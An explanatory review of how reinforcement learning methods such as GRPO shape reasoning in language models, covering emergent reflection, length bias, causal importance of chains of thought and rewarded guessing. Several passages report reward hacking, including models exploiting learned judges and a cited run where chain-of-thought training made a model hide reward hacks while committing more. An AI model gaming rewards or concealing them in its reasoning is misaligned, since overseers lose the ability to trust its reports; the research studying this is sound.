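# What drives emergent reasoning in reinforcement learning of language models, and how informative the reward must be

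## How does reinforcement learning train a language model to reason?

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards whatever earned more. AI companies use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable answers. A model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. Although the working isn't graded, models trained this way often start to write longer solutions, check intermediate results, and try another approach when one fails.

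### The model before reinforcement learning

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

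To produce text, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling, and because of the randomness the same question can get a different answer each time. (The temperature setting controls how much randomness there is: at 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unaltered, and lower values favour the likeliest tokens.) The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

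$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The letter $\pi$ stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions. The language model is the policy, and each token is an action.

A base model continues text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition-style problems. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a template, which is fixed text describing a conversation in which an assistant solves the user's problem. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a template.

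Developers usually turn a base model into one that answers questions through supervised fine-tuning. They collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token method. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, only a way to score what the model produces by itself.

A language model trained to reason mostly produces a chain of thought, the intermediate text that comes before the final answer. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2021, in which models did better on multi-step computations when the prompt told them to go step by step and write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". The name "chain of thought" followed in 2022. In the same year, a method called STaR fine-tuned models on their own correct solutions, which is already close to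 reinforcement learning. The text helps because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Dionisopoulos and colleagues propose a practical test for a chain of thought, which is whether it makes the correct answer more probable than if the model had answered immediately. The text can pass this test without being readable or even staying in one language.

The last component is the verifier, the program that marks answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI describes a simple one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, the model has to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, and the program scores the answer 1 if it matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs a set of test cases. The company left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also chose not to use a second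 neural network to judge reasoning tasks, because it had observed that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws during long training runs, a problem called reward hacking.

Simple answer-matching can fail when answers come in many formats. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed and its academic partners, used a language model to rewrite the training questions so that every answer was an integer. Where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$. Researchers call training on automatically checked answers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Because the check covers only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

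### One step of GRPO

Most experiments on this subject use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, using a learned reward model instead of a rule-based checker. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but Bay and Yearick still called GRPO the workhorse of the field in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026).

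At the start of each training step, the current model samples $G$ complete answers, called rollouts, to each question $q$. Each rollout $o_1, \dots, o_G$ has its own chain of thought. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 rollouts per question. The *DeepSeek-R1* runs used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step.

The verifier then gives each rollout a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages:

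$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean from the mark measures how much better or worse this rollout did than the model's average on this question. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the marks in the group vary, puts these differences on a common scale.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so each of the two successes counts three times as much as each of the six failures. With six correct rollouts out of eight, each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. Rewards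 of −1 and +1, which *DAPO* uses, give the same advantages as 0 and 1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the shift and the rescaling.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes for the all-correct case that the normalised advantage is then undefined. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, and the question does nothing to push the model towards better answers. As Bay and Yearick explain, a group is useful only if it contains both successes to imitate and failures to move away from. The spread of rewards within a group therefore matters a good deal.

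Next, GRPO assigns each rollout's advantage to every token in that rollout. If a correct rollout contains an arithmetic slip that later cancels out, the tokens in the slip get +1.73, the same as the tokens in the decisive step. GRPO cannot distinguish between them within a single rollout.

The update then changes the parameters $\theta$ so as to increase $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$, the GRPO objective from *DeepSeekMath*, which is easier to read in parts:

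$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} J_i\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\big(m_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and over the rollouts sampled for them. One sum adds $J_i$ over the $G$ rollouts, and the other adds $m_{i,t}$, less a penalty, over the $|o_i|$ tokens of rollout $i$. Dividing by $|o_i|$ gives every rollout the same total weight, regardless of length. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of rollout $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the version of the model that generated the rollout. Both probabilities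 depend on $h_{i,t}$, the question plus everything in the rollout before that token. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely. Because the ratio is multiplied by the advantage, the objective rises when tokens from above-average rollouts become more likely and tokens from below-average rollouts become less likely.

### Clipping and the distance penalty

The function "clip" replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ with $1+\varepsilon$. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose a token in one of the two correct rollouts above, with advantage 1.73, has a ratio of 1.5. The unclipped product is 2.60 and the clipped product is 2.08. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.08, which doesn't change if the ratio rises further, so raising the token's probability no longer increases the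 objective.

If the ratio has instead fallen to 0.5, the products are 0.87 unclipped and 1.39 clipped. The minimum is the unclipped value, so the objective still pushes the token's probability back up. For tokens from wrong rollouts, clipping removes the incentive to reduce the probability further once the ratio falls below the lower limit. In both cases, clipping limits the incentive to move too far in the rewarded direction but still allows corrections. A ratio can still pass the limit because updates driven by other tokens also change it.

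Clipping does nothing at the first update on a batch of rollouts, because the new and old models are still identical and every ratio is 1. But generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so laboratories prefer to make several updates from each batch. In the *DeepSeek-R1* runs, the model wrote 8,192 rollouts at a time, and the trainer split them into 16 smaller batches with an update after each. By the later batches, the model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, give this as the reason clipping is necessary, since it keeps text that has become too untypical of the current model from influencing the update.

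The clipping rule predates language-model reasoning and comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, training averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average is negative because of a very low score on one task.

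It is less settled how tightly to clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one when training a language model. *DAPO* clips this ratio at 0.8 and 1.28. The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used $\varepsilon = 10$, which lets a token become eleven times as likely before the clip takes effect. DeepSeek warns that a low $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

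The limits are proportional to a token's current probability, so they restrict increases for rare tokens more than for common ones. In an example from *DAPO* with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. This difference is part of the dispute over why random rewards can raise some models' scores.

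The remaining term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is optional. It penalises distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood when training began. The distance is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

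with both probabilities taken at token $t$ of rollout $i$. The expression is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's first model to learn reasoning without any supervised fine-tuning, used 0.001, and its trainers replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the leash was both long and movable.

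Many later projects drop the penalty term. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty made sense when the reward came from a learned model, which is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A rule that compares answers does not have this limitation. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation the reference model would use.

### PPO, plain policy gradient and the later variants

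The simplest relative of GRPO is the plain policy gradient. It adjusts the parameters in the direction

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, $a_t$ the action (a token), $s_t$ the situation (everything written so far), and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the change in parameters that would raise the token's log-probability fastest. Standard versions use a batch of samples for a single update and then throw it away. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same samples often produce destructively large changes, and they designed PPO to make reuse safe.

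PPO also needs to estimate the advantage at each token. It does this with a value function, a second network that is usually about as large as the language model and learns to predict the remaining reward. GRPO removes this network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

Memory is one reason for that choice, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives another, specific to long chains of thought. A model that revises its work may later contradict what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict from a partial solution whether the whole will be correct, which is what the value network has to do. The company compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. The setting $\lambda$ governs how PPO combines the value network's predictions with the actual rewards. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda = 0.95$, but came close to it once the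 researchers had tuned $\lambda$ to 1.0. So the case for GRPO here rests more on memory and convenience than on better results. GRPO can also be slow. Wang, Li and colleagues point out in *SPPO* that generating many rollouts per question just to estimate an average severely limits training speed.

Among the later variants, Dr. GRPO (from Liu and colleagues) removes the divisions by standard deviation and by length, and DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and replaces groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others, and GSPO (from Zheng and colleagues) clips whole answers instead of tokens. Researchers also combine these methods. For example, Dionisopoulos and colleagues train a model to play chess using Dr. GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit and no KL penalty.

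### Terms for measuring the result

The pass rate of a question is the probability that one sampled answer to it is correct. Two successes in eight rollouts give a rough estimate of 0.25. On small test sets, researchers sample repeatedly to reduce the noise. *DAPO*, for example, runs its model 32 times on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and reports the average.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question with pass rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.25$, pass@8 is about 0.90. Even at a pass rate of 1%, pass@256 is about 0.92, so a model can have a low pass rate and a high pass@k. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 on base models to gauge whether reinforcement learning can get started, since a model that never samples a correct answer gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce.

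Policy entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define it for a question $x$ as

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta) = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with the sum running over all possible answers. If a model had just four possible answers and gave each a probability of one quarter, the entropy would be $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If it gave one answer 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy would be about 0.17. Low entropy means that the rollouts in a group resemble each other, and near-identical rollouts tend to earn identical rewards.

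Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which developers continue next-token training on selected, task-like text, such as worked mathematics. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, so a training method that only makes recall more reliable will appear to improve reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite evidence of substantial contamination in the Qwen-Math models on MATH500, a 500-question test that many experiments in this field rely on.

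### What "emergent" means, and what might cause it

Researchers use "emergent" in at least two ways. An older use refers to abilities that appear only in sufficiently large models. In work on reinforcement learning, the word refers to behaviour that appears during training without being demonstrated in that training or directly rewarded.

DeepSeek's two models illustrate which behaviors count as emergent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Its use of the tags is not emergent, because the format reward directly encouraged it. Its habit of rechecking its work is emergent, because no reward was given specifically for rechecking. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the later DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples chosen partly for their reflection and verification, so that model's rechecking has an obvious source in the examples.

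The definition deliberately leaves open whether the base model already shows the behaviour. Pre-training text contains many examples of people noticing their own mistakes, so the base model may already do this in a small proportion of its outputs, even if the behaviour is absent from the fine-tuning data and the reward.

The reward is one of three candidate causes of the new behaviour. It enters the GRPO objective only through the advantages. If information about correctness produces the behaviour, then replacing the ground-truth reward, which depends on whether the answer is correct, with a random reward, which is assigned by chance, should stop it.

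The starting model is another factor because it generates the first rollouts, and GRPO can raise or lower the probability only of text that has been sampled. If a base model never checks its work, GRPO can't assign an advantage to checking. Mid-training and contamination are part of this factor, since both change what the model is likely to write when reinforcement learning begins.

The remaining factors are the training questions and the algorithm. The difficulty of the questions for the model determines how many groups contain both correct and incorrect answers, and the model learns only from those groups. The details of the algorithm also matter a lot. ByteDance's team trained Qwen2.5-32B to score 30 points on AIME 2024 with ordinary GRPO and 50 with its full set of modifications.

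A training algorithm can also produce text that only looks like reasoning. GRPO divides a rollout's loss by its length, so it penalises a wrong rollout with an advantage of −0.58 by 0.0029 per token if the rollout is 200 tokens long, but by only 0.00029 per token if it is 2,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. If they are right, some of the growth in length that observers took for deeper thought may come from dividing by length.

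## What reasoning behaviour appears during training, and does it produce the answers?

The best-known case of emergent reasoning is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025. A later version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in Nature that September. The company suspected that human-written solutions would limit what a model tried, so it skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with about 685 billion parameters.

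### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek used a fixed template that required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own tags. It didn't mention checking, backtracking or any other method, because DeepSeek wanted to see what would develop without such hints. The rewards for a correct answer and for the right format had equal weight. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million in total.

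Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several sampled answers to each problem. Both final scores are well above the average for human competitors. Nature Asia reports 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained with worked examples, so the examples and the accompanying extra training stages added less than two points on this test.

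The answers also became much longer. On 500 MATH questions, Liu and colleagues found that the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in the trained model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the growth during training as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", but at least part of it had an outside cause. At step 8,200 the trainers doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. Presumably some rollouts had been hitting the old limit, and a rollout that stops before its final answer can't earn the accuracy reward.

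The passage that made the run famous comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$, where $a>1$. The model squares both sides twice and reaches $x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0$. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and goes back to the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as a model learning to rethink, and reports that at one point in training the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often in its reflections.

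The equation the model had reached is correct, and its second attempt begins with the same squaring as the first. The published extract stops before the model gives an answer. The extract is good evidence that the model rethinks, but not that rethinking helped.

People use "emergent reasoning" to mean higher accuracy, longer text, or reasoning that the answer depends on. DeepSeek measured accuracy and length directly, but it is an inference that the answers depend on the text. Accuracy and length can each increase without the other, and a model can write out reasoning that has no effect on its answer.

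### Was there an "aha moment"?

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base because earlier critics of the "aha moment" had tested only other base models. The model was already writing phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." before any reinforcement learning.

To measure this, they collected 40,000 responses from each of several base models and searched them for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response contained self-reflection, and combined the two tests because each made mistakes. For example, the phrase search wrongly counted a response that was trying successive values of $k$, because it included the instruction to increase $k$ "and check again". They left out "wait", the word DeepSeek counted, because it gave too many false positives.

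Nearly all of the base models reflected on at least some questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so more often than its base model, so training seems to have amplified an existing behaviour. Experiments that prime a model with such behaviours before training also suggest that it matters how much a model shows them at the start.

It is also doubtful that these behaviours appear suddenly. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and the average response grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand steps. Reflection, verification and exploration of alternatives were all visible by step 10. Over 1,800 steps, words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more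 common, with no jumps. The study shows that a model can acquire these behaviours without a sudden change, but it can't rule one out in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the Qwen model was much smaller and had already been through instruction tuning.

Responses that include reflection also aren't reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for its difficulty, but a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection could help during training by widening the range of solutions the model tries, even if it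 doesn't help afterwards.

In *Logic-RL*, the result depended on the word:

| Word in the response | Answer score compared with responses lacking it |
|---|---|
| "verify", "re-evaluate", "wait", "yet" | higher |
| "recheck", "reevaluate" | lower |
| certain words from another language | generally lower |

The hyphen in "re-evaluate" probably doesn't itself make the model reason better. Xie and colleagues found that the unhyphenated "reevaluate" rarely appeared, and suggest that the model does better with words it saw more often in pre-training. They also suggest that "recheck" signals uncertainty about the answer. If so, the word appears when a solution is already likely to be wrong, and banning it wouldn't help.

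DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. When DeepSeek rewarded the later DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language, its performance got slightly worse, although the *Logic-RL* correlation would suggest an improvement. Both results can be true because the models and tasks differ, but the mismatch is a reason to prefer experiments that change the text over experiments that count words in it.

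### Length bias and Dr. GRPO

The length bias that Liu and colleagues describe in GRPO affects correct answers as well as wrong ones. The table shows the weight with which the update pushes each token up or down in the earlier example of eight rollouts, two of them correct. It assumes that both the correct and the wrong answers include short and long ones. The last column is for Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, which divides every rollout by the same constant (3,000 here) and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

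| Rollout | GRPO, per token | Dr. GRPO, per token |
|---|---|---|
| correct, 200 tokens | +1.73 / 200 = +0.0087 | +0.75 / 3,000 = +0.00025 |
| correct, 2,000 tokens | +1.73 / 2,000 = +0.00087 | +0.75 / 3,000 = +0.00025 |
| wrong, 200 tokens | −0.58 / 200 = −0.0029 | −0.25 / 3,000 = −0.00008 |
| wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 / 2,000 = −0.00029 | −0.25 / 3,000 = −0.00008 |

(The Dr. GRPO numbers are all smaller, but a larger learning rate would make up for that.)

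Over many updates, GRPO suppresses short wrong answers faster than long ones, so the wrong answers that remain get longer. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. This length bias should therefore lengthen text mostly on hard questions, where most rollouts are wrong. Dr. GRPO, by contrast, penalises every token of every wrong answer in a group equally.

Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that a supervised variant trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how correct and incorrect samples contribute to training, and finds the same performance trends under the corrected algorithm as under the standard one. So the bias may affect length more than accuracy.

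Liu and colleagues found the same problem as in GRPO in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, which divide by response length even though PPO's formula doesn't. They speculate that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where every text has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Several projects had used PPO to replicate DeepSeek's growth in response length, and those replications had the same confounder.

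To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising, but after it levelled off they kept growing only under GRPO. On the test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers. The results were similar for a Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for emerging long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

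It is hard to say how much of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers came from this bias. Its wrong answers grew about eightfold, from 1,039 characters to 8,206, but its correct answers also grew about eightfold, though the bias should have shortened them. Correct answers grew partly because the trained model solves harder questions, which need longer solutions, but this can hardly explain a factor of eight, so I think something besides the bias lengthened them. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* is also written for whole answers and doesn't divide by length, so it is unclear from the paper whether the training code had the bias at all.

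Accuracy can also rise without very long answers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight processors and limited its answers to 3,000 tokens. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 to 13 of the 30 problems.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A reward for final answers does not directly encourage a model to use the space set aside for reasoning. Under the early rules of *Logic-RL*, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning and answered immediately, or filled the space with phrases like "thinking process here". Xie and colleagues had to add format rules to stop this. A subtler possibility is that a model writes plausible reasoning but would have given the same answer without it.

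Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short. They took a chain of thought of $T$ tokens, kept only the first $k$, and forced the model to answer immediately. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after this cut, and $p_T$ its probability after the full chain. Their measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is the average difference between the two:

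$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, giving the original answer or not. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 before the reasoning and 0.95 after it, the divergence is about 0.005 (with natural logarithms), so the reasoning made almost no difference. If the probability is 0.05 before and 0.95 after, the divergence is about 0.5.

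Yu and colleagues' other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), assesses whether an outsider could follow the text. They delete the final answer from the chain of thought and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. A chain can pass with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

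They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Gains in accuracy correlated with changes in SR (0.57) but not significantly with changes in CIR (0.17). Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

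The trained model's written reasoning differed between tasks. On geometry problems, it wrote out slopes and line equations and then calculated where the lines met. On a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, it often wrote only a general plan, without the intermediate grids, but its accuracy still improved.

A low CIR doesn't prove by itself that the reasoning was useless, because the measure also penalises the kind of checking that made DeepSeek-R1-Zero famous. Suppose a model works out the answer in the first fifth of its text and spends the rest checking it. The probability of the answer is 0.05 during the first fifth and 0.95 afterwards, so CIR is only about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, even though the answer depended entirely on the working.

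Yu and colleagues use a better control: they train the model without reasoning. They put the opening answer tag straight after the question, so that the model had to answer immediately, and left the rest of the training unchanged. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5 points less accurate than the ones trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate, so the written reasoning improved accuracy on some tasks but not others.

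The experiment used small models and mostly short puzzles. A model that solves competition mathematics over thousands of tokens probably can't work out the answer before it starts writing, so we shouldn't assume that the same share of its reasoning is idle. But the experiment shows that rising accuracy and a visible chain of thought aren't enough to establish that the chain produced the answers.

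Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the reasoning matter more. One was to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, with the final answers left out. They tried this on eight tasks where both scores, CIR and SR, were near zero. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without examples, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. This suggests the original model rarely wrote usable reasoning on these tasks, so the reward had little to reinforce.

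The other way was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Raising one measure generally raised the other, so the answer depended more on the reasoning, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. To check that the model wasn't copying the question into its reasoning to pass the SR test, the researchers removed paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

### Rewarded guesses

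A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution, and Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, argue that GRPO makes this worse by giving rare successes extra weight. With $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong rollouts in a group, the advantage of a correct one simplifies to

$$\hat{A}^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}$$

In a group of 16 answers, a single correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when eight are correct. The larger advantage is sensible if the lone success comes from rare good reasoning. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so a lone success is weak evidence of reasoning.

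Wang and colleagues split the probability of a correct answer into two parts:

$$p = p_r + (1-p_r)\,p_g$$

where $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning and $p_g$ the probability of hitting it some other way. If a model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random, then $p = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.325$. Fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning, and GRPO reinforces all of them alike.

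Dr. GRPO reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the lone success gets 0.94 and each success in the balanced group gets 0.5, a ratio of about 1.9 instead of 3.9.

The problem is less obvious for mathematics with free-form answers. Wang and colleagues classified the answers in a MATH training set of about 7,500 problems and found that 56% belonged to limited categories such as small whole numbers and simple fractions. The share was 69% among the easiest problems, which a model solves first. A model that always answered "2" would score 2.69%.

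Some of these figures are less alarming than they sound. The limited categories include all whole numbers from −100 to 100, where a blind guess is right about once in 200 tries. The paper's own guessing rates average about 1.5% over the whole set. The paper also gives 20.6% as the score from choosing at random among the ten most common answers. That can't be right, because choosing among them at random can't beat always choosing the most common one, which scores 2.69%. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among those ten. Still, a model that has narrowed the possibilities without solving the problem will guess much better than chance.

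As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same advantage however rare it is, and scales the penalties on wrong rollouts so that the total is still zero. They tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-Math (multiple choice) | 59.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 31.9 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
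| MATH-500 (free-form) | 48.4 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| Average of eight tests | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.6 |

The pattern fits the theory, since the gains are on multiple-choice tests and MATH-500 got worse. On AQuA, training with GRPO left the model with a lower score than it had before training. But the differences are small in absolute terms. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, so the gap there may be as small as four questions, and on a 3-billion-parameter model the average gain over GRPO shrank to one point. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure reasoning ability directly, so the claim that GRPO had taught the model to guess remains an inference. Sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than guessing does, and under certain assumptions GRPO provably favours correct chains of thought on average.

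### Training on the written reasoning

Rewards can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts on the chain of thought, Google analysed a small existing run that wasn't part of any production model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning reward hacks about as often as before.

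This complicates the proposal to reward CIR and SR, which also puts training pressure on the chain of thought. SR depends on how another model interprets the text, so the trained model could learn to write a convincing derivation that it doesn't use. CIR is harder to raise through wording alone, because the answer has to change when the text is cut. But a model might learn to withhold an answer it could have given at the start.

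## How can a reward for the final answer teach the steps before it?

GRPO scores whole rollouts, so a single rollout gives no evidence about which of its steps mattered, but many rollouts together do. If solutions that begin by writing out the equations reach the right answer more often than solutions that don't, the tokens in those equations receive more positive than negative advantage over many groups. The tokens in an irrelevant remark receive about equal amounts of each. On this account, the reward teaches the steps by selection, making whatever successful rollouts have in common more frequent.

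### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model approaches a type of question with one of several strategies, and let $p(s)$ be the share of rollouts that use strategy $s$. An update should favour strategies with a high advantage $A(s)$ without moving too far from the current model. One way to express this is to choose the new shares $p'(s)$ that maximise

$$\sum_s p'(s)\,A(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{\eta}\sum_s p'(s)\log\frac{p'(s)}{p(s)}$$

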